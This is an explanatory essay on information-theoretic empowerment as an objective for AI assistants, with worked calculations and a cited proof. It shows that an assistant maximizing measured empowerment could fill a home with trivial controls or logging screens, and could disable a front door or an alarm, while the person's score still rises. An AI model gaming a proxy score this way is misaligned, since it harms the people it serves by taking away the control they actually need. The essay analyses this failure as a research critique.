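# How an AI could raise measured human empowerment by giving people trivial kinds of control

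## What empowerment measures and why an assistant might be told to raise it

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions can change what happens next. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a person. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as a general motive for living and artificial agents. Researchers have since proposed that AI assistants act to keep the empowerment of the people they serve high.

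The empowerment score depends on how many different effects a person can produce, whether or not anyone cares about them. Suppose an assistant that runs a house fills it with lamps that change colour at every gesture and screens that trace the occupant's every step, but the front door no longer opens. The occupant can now bring about far more distinguishable situations than before, so empowerment has gone up, even though the occupant cannot get to work or see a doctor. A control channel is any route by which a person's actions make a distinguishable difference to the world. The lamps and screens are trivial channels because their effects bear on nothing the occupant wants or could plausibly want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that environments of this kind exist. In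 them, a board of free switches that leaves every goal on a list out of reach scores higher than an interface through which the person can attain any of those goals.

### Actions, states and bits

An action is anything the agent can do in one time step, such as pressing a switch or staying put. A state describes the situation after the action, in as much detail as the modeller chooses to record. We write A for the action and S for the resulting state, and treat both as random variables.

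The entropy of S is the uncertainty about the state before anyone looks:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, a lamp with four equally likely colours has 2 bits, and a lamp that is certainly on has none. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

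I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

If the occupant presses "on" half the time and "off" half the time, and the switch works, then H(S) is 1 bit, H(S|A) is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information counts variation in the lamp only to the extent that it depends on what the occupant does. If someone disconnects the switch and the lamp flickers at random, the lamp varies as much as before, but the mutual information is 0 because knowing which button the occupant pressed no longer helps predict the lamp's state.

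Mutual information also depends on habit. An occupant who always presses "on" produces none, even with a perfect switch. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the most favourable way of choosing the inputs:

C = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions p(a)

The "channel" is the table of probabilities p(s|a), which gives the chance of each outcome for each action. Its capacity is the most information the actions can reliably carry to the outcomes. A working switch has a capacity of 1 bit whatever the occupant does with it. If 11 in 100 presses do the opposite of what the occupant chose, the capacity falls to half a bit.

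Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), applied this to an agent in its surroundings. A sequence of n actions is the signal that the agent sends, the environment is the channel, and the reading of the agent's sensor after n steps is the signal that arrives. Their n-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

with the maximum taken over all distributions of action sequences. An agent with a hundred different actions that all look the same in their results has an empowerment of zero. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit.

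The maximization measures what the agent could do from its current state and doesn't predict what it will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that would like to stand where it could jump off a cliff but never jumps, because the fall would leave it with fewer options. The same holds when the agent is a person whom an assistant serves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximizing input as a way to score the state, separate from any model of what the human will do. A new control channel can therefore raise the person's score as soon as it exists, even if they never use it.

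In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani derive in *Empowerment* (2013). Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and the capacity is the largest value H(S) can take. Entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, and some distribution over action sequences makes them so.

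An agent on an open square grid has five moves: left, right, forward, back and stay. In one step it can reach 5 different cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of empowerment. In a corridor one cell wide, the agent still has five moves, but two of them run into the walls and leave it where it was, as staying does. It can reach only 3 cells, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Over n steps, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells on the open grid and 2n + 1 in a long corridor.

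| Steps | Open grid: cells | Open grid: bits | Corridor: cells | Corridor: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 11 | 3.46 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra bit means twice as many reachable states. Much of the measure's appeal is that its values match the ordinary sense that open ground gives more freedom of movement than a passage does.

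### From a motive for agents to an aim for assistants

The 2005 proposal concerned an agent's own motives. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity behind several things that organisms seek: sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee, money for a person. Each of these increases what its holder could do. Othello players had similarly found that it usually helps to have more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. The three researchers suspected that evolution could not teach an organism the right response to every situation through death alone, and that a general preference for having options might make up for this. They summarized the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

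Salge and Polani applied the measure to other people's options. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot cannot follow such laws unless it understands words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers still argue about. Salge and Polani instead proposed three capacities. The robot's own empowerment would stand in for self-preservation, and the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors would keep the robot responsive. Human empowerment, the capacity from the human's actions to the human's own senses, would stand in for protection, and the robot would try to raise it through its own choice of actions. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person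 pass, so the robot has a reason to do this without a programmed rule about lasers. It has that reason only when the person is close enough to the beam to use the gap.

They proposed the measure as a heuristic to use alongside the robot's main task and said it was not a complete account of ethical behaviour. To use it, the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and a time horizon. If the horizon is short, a restriction that protects people's options in later years registers only as a loss.

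Several groups then built assistants on this idea. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a human-empowerment term to an assistant's reward. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trained agents to increase the number of states another agent can reach, for example by holding a door open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) rewarded an assistant for how much the human's current action influences later states, and extended the approach from simple grids to a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Its assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants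 preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time.

Empowerment attracts these researchers mainly because the assistant need not work out what the person wants. Du and colleagues picture a robot that controls four doors. It guesses that the person is heading for door B and opens it, but the person wanted C. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C. They also simulated a person hemmed in at the centre of a grid by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from among all the squares got the person there in 50 percent of trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time. But when the inferring assistant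 had only two candidate goals, including the true one, it also succeeded every time, and the person needed an average of 2.57 steps, against 4.8 with empowerment. Empowerment has the advantage when there are many possible goals or when the list of candidates omits the true one.

Those cases may be typical. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that people's goals can be ambiguous or even contradictory. Heitzig and Potham cite arguments that goals change and that observers cannot determine them from behaviour (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026).

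Respect for autonomy is another reason. Even an assistant that knows the goal has to decide how much to do itself. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person through. Du and colleagues point out that only clearing the path leaves the person as the main actor. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make important decisions without prescribing the outcome. The measure also needs no shared language or task description, and Salge and Polani stress that the same principle applies to robots with very different bodies.

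All this rests on a claim about what people want. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that people with different values would all like more wealth, health and power, at least as options. Franzmeyer and colleagues make a related argument from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to need the same means. This is a strong argument for the options that many goals require, such as money and freedom of movement, but a much weaker one for empowerment as the formula defines it, because the formula counts every distinguishable option equally.

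Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, their version of empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward that the human obtains: the square root of empowerment is at most a constant times that reward. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Under that assumption, someone in a house is as likely to care about the colour of a lamp as about an open front door, so being able to reach more states does raise their expected reward. Without the assumption, the theorem does not guarantee this. Heitzig and Potham object on similar grounds that the capacity measure has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose an alternative, individual power, which is calculated from the chances of reaching each of many possible goals.

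### Effects on the senses and effects on the world

The letter S has so far stood for two different things. In the 2005 definition it is the reading of the agent's own sensor. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted a measure that an agent could compute for itself, without what they call a "god's eye view" of the world. They ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does for someone who feels the hand move, but not if the only thing recorded is which page lies open. Similarly, a neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly.

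Measured empowerment depends on what the agent's sensor records. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent could push on an open grid. When the sensor recorded only the agent's position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. When it also recorded the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could reach up to 221 combinations of the two positions.

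Later work on assistants mostly measures effects on the state of the world. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues counted the distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Myers and colleagues use a joint state of human and robot, with no separate observations for either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories of states and let the person adjust each action to what has happened so far. Over three steps, a lamp that the occupant can switch or leave alone has two possible final states but eight possible histories. Counting final states gives 1 bit, while counting histories gives 3 bits, the most that two actions per step allow.

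S therefore depends on which features of the world the modeller chooses to track, and at what resolution. If these tracked variables are the person's sensations, a screen that mirrors every gesture scores well, while a vote or an investment whose result the person never learns scores nothing. If they are states of the world, the unseen result counts, but so does an unseen change in a device behind the wall. Neither choice requires the control to be useful. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this in 2005. They imagined a creature that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes, and observed that selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash whether or not the flash was useful.

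## Why worthless effects raise the score

Effects like the flash in the dark or the lamps in the house can make up most of a person's score because of how channel capacity is calculated. The examples below that involve a house, a remote control or a screen that logs moves are our own, worked out from the published formulas.

### Outcomes without meanings

Written out in full, mutual information is a sum over all pairs of an action a and an outcome s:

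I(A;S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, and the outcomes' names serve only to tell its terms apart. If we give each outcome a new, distinct name, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. Its value therefore stays the same for every choice of p(a), and so does its maximum, the capacity.

A lamp switch and an alarm button that summons an ambulance each offer two choices with two results. If we replace "lamp on" with "ambulance called" and "lamp off" with "no ambulance", the lamp's table of probabilities becomes the alarm's, so both have a capacity of 1 bit when they work perfectly. Reliability does affect the score. If 11 in 100 uses of the alarm do the opposite of what the occupant chose, a perfect lamp scores twice as high as the alarm. Swapping what the buttons do doesn't change the score, as long as each button still has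 its own effect.

*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* applies the same formula, with the same results, to a lattice of sites that can each flip between up and down. If more of a site's neighbours point one way than the other, flipping the site reverses what it senses, so the capacity is 1 bit whether the majority points up or down. If the neighbours are evenly split, the site senses the same thing whether or not it flips, so the capacity is 0.

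Klyubin and colleagues saw this neutrality as the main advantage of using information theory, because the measure then does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. In their companion paper, they suggested that its "greatest power" comes partly from nobody having to assign such meanings from outside.

Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon partly solves this problem, because an ambulance has later consequences that a lamp lacks. Klyubin and colleagues propose treating all the actions of a dead agent as having the same effect, which brings its empowerment to zero. Suppose that the occupant will die without an ambulance and that the horizon covers the following month. Failing to call leads to a single outcome, while calling allows every distinguishable way the month could go for a survivor. The alarm now adds far more to the score than a lamp does, but only because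 of the number of different things the survivor could bring about, whatever they are. The same rescue therefore adds more to the score when the house is full of lamps than when it has none.

### Controls that work at the same time

Now suppose that the occupant can set every device in the house with a single spoken command. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that we can always treat several actuators as one, whose settings are the combinations of the separate settings. If the devices work without error and do not interfere with one another, the number of reachable states is the product of the numbers for each device. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

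log₂(n₁ × n₂ × n₃) = log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃

A door lock with two settings, heating with four and an alarm call with two have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, or 4 bits (1 for the lock, 2 for the heating and 1 for the call). If the assistant installs 20 lamps that the occupant can switch separately, their 2²⁰ combinations add 20 bits, raising the total to 24. If the assistant then disconnects the lock and the alarm call, the total falls by only 2 bits, to 22. The occupant can no longer work the lock or call for help, but the score is five and a half times what it was before the assistant installed the lamps.

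Two lamps would have made up for the lock and the call, and a third would have produced a net gain. The capacities of noisy devices add in the same way if the noise in each device is independent of the noise in the others.

Two things add less to the score when a person controls both through the same movements. The agent in the pushable-box experiment moves the box by walking into it, so it cannot choose its own position and the box's independently, and the box adds no more than 1.86 bits to its five-step empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues called the box an "extra reservoir for empowerment". *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that the score jumps once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach such an object, and presents this as a sign that the measure picks out interesting places. But the calculation uses only the box's position, so the jump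 is the same whether the box is empty or contains medicine.

### Options that compete for one action

People can often do only one thing at a time. If the occupant chooses a single option per step, and each option has its own distinguishable result, the number of outcomes is a sum instead of a product. With u useful options and t trivial ones,

C = log₂(u + t)

An occupant with four useful options has a score of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the occupant loses two of them and gains 28 trivial ones, the score more than doubles to log₂ 30, about 4.91 bits.

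Trivial options raise the score much more slowly under this rule. Adding 28 of them to four useful options raises it by 3 bits, whereas 28 lamps that work at the same time would raise it by 28. But each new option lowers the value of the existing ones. The table shows what happens to a person who starts with four useful options and loses two.

| Trivial options present | Score with 4 useful options | Score with 2 useful options | Cost of losing two |
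|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 4 | 3.00 bits | 2.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 12 | 4.00 bits | 3.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 28 | 5.00 bits | 4.91 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 124 | 7.00 bits | 6.98 bits | 0.02 bits |

When all the devices work at once, the lock adds 1 bit to the score however many lamps surround it. But when the person can use only one option at a time, adding gadgets reduces how much the score falls if the lock is lost. With 124 gadgets in the house, removing two useful options lowers the score by less than a fortieth of a bit, so an assistant that gained that much by removing them would have reason to do it. The same applies to the toggle board in the proof by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where the person flips one switch per step.

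### The action ceiling

Gadgets cannot raise the score without limit, because a person has only so many different things to do. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it as the uncertainty about the actions minus what remains of that uncertainty once the outcome is known:

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most H(A). With |A| actions per step, there are |A|ᵀ possible sequences over T steps, and the entropy of a sequence is at most the logarithm of that number. Therefore

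E ≤ log₂(|A|ᵀ) = T·log₂|A|

This limit is the action ceiling. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the same limit for a person who adjusts each action to what has happened so far. The house with 24 bits stays within it because a single spoken command there can take 2²⁴ forms.

Capacity also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the tracked variables can distinguish. In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings and let its set of actions evolve. When they allowed it to jump farther, its empowerment reached 4 bits (log₂ 16) in all six places they tried, which is the most that any set of actions could achieve with that sensor.

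In ordinary surroundings, the second limit usually applies long before the first. An agent with five moves has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences over five steps, but on an open grid these lead to only 61 cells, because many sequences end in the same place. Stepping left and then right, for example, has the same result as standing still. Empowerment is therefore 5.93 bits, well below the action ceiling of 11.61 bits.

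Klyubin and colleagues observe that empowerment in a grid world grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The ceiling grows linearly, so the gap between them widens over time. After 50 steps the agent can reach 5,101 cells, which gives 12.32 bits of empowerment, while the ceiling is 116.10 bits.

### A screen that logs every move

The difference between 5.93 and 11.61 bits arises because different sequences of moves can end in the same place, and someone who sees only the final position cannot tell them apart. An echo display, which only records or mirrors a person's actions, can add the whole difference to the score. Suppose the assistant installs a screen that lists the occupant's last five moves. Each of the 3,125 sequences now ends with a different list, so empowerment nearly doubles to log₂ 3,125 = 11.61 bits, the action ceiling, although the occupant cannot reach any new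 cells.

The screen can also give a confined person the same score as a free one. In a sealed space one cell wide, all five moves leave the occupant in the same spot, so empowerment is zero. If the screen logs attempted moves, the score rises to 11.61 bits here too. The table compares three settings, first with only the final position recorded and then with the whole path recorded, as in the version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use.

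| Setting, five steps | Final position only | Whole path | With the logging screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5.93 bits | 11.61 bits | 11.61 bits |
| Corridor one cell wide | 3.46 bits | 7.92 bits | 11.61 bits |
| Sealed cell | 0 bits | 0 bits | 11.61 bits |

On the open grid, a record of the whole path already shows every move, so the screen adds nothing to the score. The screen raises the score most where the person otherwise has the least control.

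Once the score reaches its ceiling, no useful change can raise it unless the person gets more actions or more time. H(A|S), the remaining uncertainty about the occupant's actions, is then zero because the screen shows exactly what the occupant did. Suppose the assistant now repairs the front door, or finds a doctor who answers the telephone. The occupant's actions have new consequences, but the screen already shows those actions, so the uncertainty cannot fall further and the score stays at 11.61 bits. An assistant that maximizes this score therefore has no reason to open the sealed cell. Removing the door or the doctor also leaves the score unchanged, because the screen still shows every action.

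Adding actions raises the ceiling whether or not they are useful. If the assistant supplies five extra buttons, the occupant has ten actions per step and the ceiling rises to 5·log₂ 10 = 16.61 bits. The score reaches this ceiling as long as the screen logs the buttons, even if they aren't connected to anything else.

Salge, Glackin and Polani described a similar case in 2013. They imagined an agent that could sense every action it had taken in the past. Such an agent can tell all its action sequences apart, so its empowerment is the same wherever it stands. They called this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that know everything and can do anything find no structure in the world and have to act through more limited figures, as the gods did in the Trojan War. They worried that a score with the same value everywhere gives an agent no guidance about where to go. When an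 assistant computes such a score for someone else, the score gives the assistant no reason to prefer an open street to a locked room for that person. Salge, Glackin and Polani concluded that an agent's sensing and acting need limits, but left open how strict those limits should be.

The effect may not require a screen. Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition allows other variables, including the agent's memory, to replace the final sensor reading. Under that version, a person who remembers the last five moves reaches the maximum score without any equipment.

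An incomplete log is less damaging. If the screen shows only the last three moves, an occupant of the open grid can reach 13 × 125 = 1,625 combinations of position and list, or 10.67 bits, while an occupant of the sealed cell can reach only the 125 lists, or 6.97 bits. The screen still accounts for most of the score, but being able to walk around once again adds 3.70 bits. Real people have far more than five possible actions, and few devices would record them all, so a real assistant would probably face this intermediate case. It would have some reason to open the door and a strong reason to improve the screen. This also assumes that the tracked variables include the screen, since a device that the modeller leaves out adds nothing to the score.

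### A robot that copies a person's movements

Salge and Polani simulated a responsive device of this kind when they tested human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. In one simulation, the robot moved in the same direction as the person whenever it had a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot could see the person, unless it was so close that its safety mechanism shut it down. The information passed through the robot itself, which detected the person's movement, moved in response, and then sensed its own new position.

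The score did not depend on how closely the robot's movement matched the person's. Salge and Polani say that "all that counts" is for the robot to respond the same way each time. A robot that fetches insulin when its owner raises a hand therefore scores no higher than one that responds by stepping left.

Salge and Polani had a good reason to reward consistency. A person who learns how the robot reacts can use gestures to direct it, which is impossible if the robot responds unpredictably or not at all. But the commands this makes possible need not be useful. Salge and Polani also note that the robot can increase transfer empowerment by adjusting its own responses. It could therefore raise the score by developing many reliable but pointless responses.

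Copying someone's movements does not automatically raise that person's own empowerment. Suppose the robot copies a person's five moves on an open grid. Its displacement always equals the person's, so its final position adds no information once the person's is known. Transfer empowerment rises from zero to 5.93 bits, while the person's own empowerment stays at 5.93. To raise the person's own empowerment, the robot would have to do what the logging screen does and preserve something that the person's final position does not show, such as the order of the moves.

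### Static, distractors and remote controls

Unlike trivial control, random variation does not raise the score. Like the lamp that flickers on its own, a television showing static has no effect on it. If each of the screen's million pixels is black or white at random, the static adds a million bits to both H(S) and H(S|A), so the difference between them does not change.

Randomness in something the occupant controls lowers the score. If half the entries on the sealed cell's logging screen, chosen at random, were each replaced by one of the five moves picked at random, each entry would be correct with a probability of 0.6, and its capacity would fall from 2.32 bits to 0.55. Over five steps, empowerment would fall from 11.61 bits to 2.75. In simulations of a robot near a person, Salge and Polani found that an unpredictable person reduced the robot's empowerment in the same way, by making the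 results of its actions harder to predict.

Rewarding empowerment avoids a problem with rewarding novelty. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which a learning system that seeks new information gets stuck watching static because it can never predict the next frame. A system that seeks empowerment doesn't get stuck this way, because it looks for a match between its actions and their outcomes, and static offers no such match. Yiu and colleagues argue that this search leads the system to relationships it can use later. For example, a child who finds that a stick moves whatever it touches can use the stick the next day to reach a toy.

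The protection disappears if the television responds to the viewer. A remote control that selects any of 100 distinguishable channels gives the viewer log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of empowerment, even if all 100 show nothing worth watching. Yiu and colleagues say that empowerment rewards the match between actions and outcomes, regardless of how rewarding the outcomes are. They also observe that people can increase empowerment by building new causal relationships into the world, such as a car's accelerator pedal. A panel of decorative lamps also adds a new causal relationship.

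A recent theorem about distractors has the same limit. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn distinguishable skills by maximizing the information that later states carry about which skill the agent used. The paper divides the state of the world into three parts. The agent's actions affect the first part. The second changes independently of the agent but influences what its actions can do, as ice on a road does for a driver. The third is independent of the agent and does not affect the first, like static on a screen. The paper proves that at least one way of maximizing empowerment ignores the third part. Under further assumptions, which favour the simplest policies and representations, the agent's learned description of the world ignores it too.

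Their experiments agree with the theorem. They added random variables to three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, controlling a four-legged "ant", and working in a kitchen using camera images. They altered one variable at a time and measured how much the agent's learned description changed. Its variance was roughly a thousand or more times greater for the variables that mattered for control than for the random ones.

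But a variable can matter to control without mattering to anyone's goals. In the theorem's terms, a lamp that the agent can switch belongs to the first part of the state, together with the front door. Bastankhah and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the learned description keeps every difference in the first two parts. Those parts must change without randomness, and for any two situations there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same fixed number of steps. This suits their aim of preparing an agent for tasks that nobody has specified yet, since any controllable feature might be needed. For the same reason, the description has to distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, just as it distinguishes an open door from a locked one.

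## A proven case where the measure prefers a useless interface

Scoring control of a lamp the same as control of a front door does no harm as long as the assistant leaves both working. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied an assistant that has to choose between giving useful control and giving useless control. In their Proposition 2, the empowerment score favours the useless control, and the difference in score has no upper limit.

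### The hub, the rooms and the toggle board

A person stands in a hub with doors to N rooms. The person has exactly one of N possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room before any other. Nobody can leave a room after entering it. The hub also has a toggle board, a panel of m switches that all start off. The switches are irrelevant to every goal, since a person who wants room 3 succeeds by entering it, however the switches are set.

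At each of T steps, the person can try one of the doors, flip one switch or wait. A robot decides which of these actions work. With the switch interface, only the switches work, and with the room interface, only the doors do. The robot does not know the person's goal, and it keeps the same interface throughout. Nothing happens by chance, and the person and the robot can both see everything.

The proof therefore comes down to counting the histories that each interface allows, since empowerment is then the logarithm of their number.

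With the switch interface, each step has m + 1 possible outcomes, because either one of the m switches changes or nothing does. Trying a door has the same effect as waiting. Comparing the board before and after a step shows which outcome occurred, so different sequences of outcomes always produce different histories. Over T steps there are (m + 1)ᵀ histories, which gives T·log₂(m + 1) bits.

With the room interface, the person decides only which room to enter and when. There are N rooms and T moments at which to enter, and the person can also wait in the hub until the end. That makes NT + 1 histories, or log₂(NT + 1) bits.

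The paper works this out for four goals, seven switches and three steps:

| | Switch interface | Room interface |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each goal | 0 | 1 |

Capability here is the probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. Someone who wants to enter room 2 gets in after one step with the room interface, but with the switch interface they try the door three times and are still in the hub. An assistant that maximizes empowerment still chooses the switch interface, because its empowerment is 5.30 bits higher.

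### Why the margin has no limit

The switch interface always scores higher if there is at least one more switch than there are goals (m ≥ N + 1), because then (m + 1)ᵀ ≥ (N + 2)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) > NT + 1.

Fewer switches are often enough. In the example with four goals and three steps, two switches allow 3³ = 27 histories, about twice as many as the four rooms do. The extra switch is necessary only when the person has a single step, because the comparison is then between m + 1 and N + 1.

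The margin is T·log₂(m + 1) − log₂(NT + 1). The number of switches appears only in the first term, so adding switches widens the margin indefinitely. Going from 7 switches to 15 adds one bit per step. More time also widens it, because the first term grows in proportion to T and the second only with its logarithm:

| Steps | Switch interface | Room interface |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
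| 10 | 30 bits | 5.36 bits |
| 100 | 300 bits | 8.65 bits |

The person still wants one of four rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think this imbalance is typical, because human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. They point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. An assistant that can give someone control over the dust can therefore add an almost unlimited number of bits to that person's measured empowerment.

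### How attainment, revelation and capacity are related

Goal revelation is the number of bits that an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If G is the goal and ξ the history, then

Rev = I(G;ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ)

The observer initially considers all N goals equally likely, so H(G) is log₂ N, and revelation cannot exceed that. With four rooms, the maximum is 2 bits, which the room interface reaches because the observer sees which room the person enters. The switch interface reveals nothing, because a person who keeps trying a locked door produces the same history whichever door it is.

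The paper's main theorem puts revelation between attainment and empowerment:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The first inequality holds because people who usually get what they want give away what it was. Imagine that the observer always guesses the goal that the history fulfilled. This guess is right at least as often as the average capability. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

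h(e) + e·log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the floor. If the person has a capability of 0.9 for each of four goals, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. It rises to 2 bits if every capability is 1, and it is zero if every capability is a quarter or less, since blind guessing would do as well. The argument needs goals that do not overlap, which is why each goal in the construction is to enter one room before any other.

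This floor increases with individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure based on the same capabilities, but is a different quantity. Heitzig and Potham proved that in a simple one-step choice with a fully rational person, individual power with an exponent of 1 is at least as large as empowerment, so individual power could not be the lowest quantity in the chain.

The second inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through what the person does, so an observer of the history can't learn more about the goal than the person's actions reveal. An exact statement of this has to account for the fact that people react to what they see. If someone watches a lamp change colour at random and calls out each colour, their words match the lamp perfectly. The mutual information between the words and the lamp is then high, even though the person has no influence on the lamp.

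The theorem therefore uses directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990. At each step, it measures only how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next state beyond what the earlier states already provide. For the person calling out colours, it is zero. Without such feedback from states to actions, directed information equals ordinary mutual information, as *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) notes.

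The last inequality holds because what the person actually does is one of the ways of behaving over which capacity takes its maximum.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The toggle board has high empowerment and no revelation. Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Rewiring an interface so that every goal produces a different goal's outcome reduces attainment to zero but leaves revelation unchanged.

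### Where the nine bits go

The difference between empowerment and goal revelation has two parts:

empowerment − goal revelation = unused capacity + goal-blind influence

Unused capacity is the influence a person could exercise but doesn't. Goal-blind influence is the influence they exercise that their goal doesn't explain, for example because they experiment or act at random.

With the switch interface, a person who pursues a goal keeps trying a door and never touches the board, so all 9 bits are unused capacity. If they give up and flip switches at random, with waiting as likely as any single switch, they use all 9 bits of influence. That influence is goal-blind, so an observer still learns nothing about which room they wanted.

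The room interface has its own gap of 1.70 bits, because empowerment counts entering room 2 at the first step, entering it at the third, and staying in the hub as different results. A person who heads straight for the right door leaves those 1.70 bits unused, while one who chooses at random when to enter turns 1.58 of them into goal-blind influence.

Pursuing a goal efficiently never requires more than log₂ N bits, however many the environment offers, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not regard unused capacity as the person's failing. They also observe that maximizing influence is the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires random behaviour, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. An assistant that maximizes empowerment is therefore increasing a quantity that is of little use to someone with a goal.

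The person could not close the gap by using the board to communicate. If they flipped the switch that matches the room they want, such as switch 2 for room 2, revelation would rise from 0 to 2 bits. It could rise no further, because four equally likely goals contain only 2 bits of uncertainty. The other 7 bits of the gap would remain, and the door would stay shut because the robot's policy does not react to the board.

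Signalling also makes the two interfaces equal in revelation, so only capability still distinguishes them. The person attains every goal with one and none with the other. The signal would be useful if the robot read it and opened the door, but that would be a third policy, under which the switches would no longer be trivial.

### How far the result depends on its design

The proposition is about a world built to make a point, so it matters which features of that world the result depends on. The world is small enough to recalculate the result with some of them changed.

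Counting whole histories raises the board's score, but the board scores higher than the room interface even without it. The older definition, which Salge, Glackin and Polani use, counts only the final state. In three steps the person can leave up to three of the seven switches on, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 configurations, or 6 bits. The room interface leads to 5 final locations, or 2.32 bits. Extra time matters less under this definition, because seven switches have only 128 settings, or 7 bits. Adding switches still widens the margin without limit.

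Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) criticised empowerment in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, giving an example where the score based on the final state depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. They thought that measuring capacity over whole trajectories might fix such cases, though they preferred a measure based on how well an agent could do under many different reward functions. Here, measuring over whole trajectories raises the margin in favour of the board from 3.68 bits to 5.30.

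The one-way rooms put useful control at a disadvantage, because the person makes one meaningful choice and then has none left. If they could instead move at every step to any room or back to the hub, the room interface would allow 5³ = 125 histories, or 3·log₂ 5 ≈ 6.97 bits. This would still be less than the board's 9 bits, but the gap would be smaller. The board would win only if it had more switches than there are goals, so the assistant would no longer prefer a board with three or four switches.

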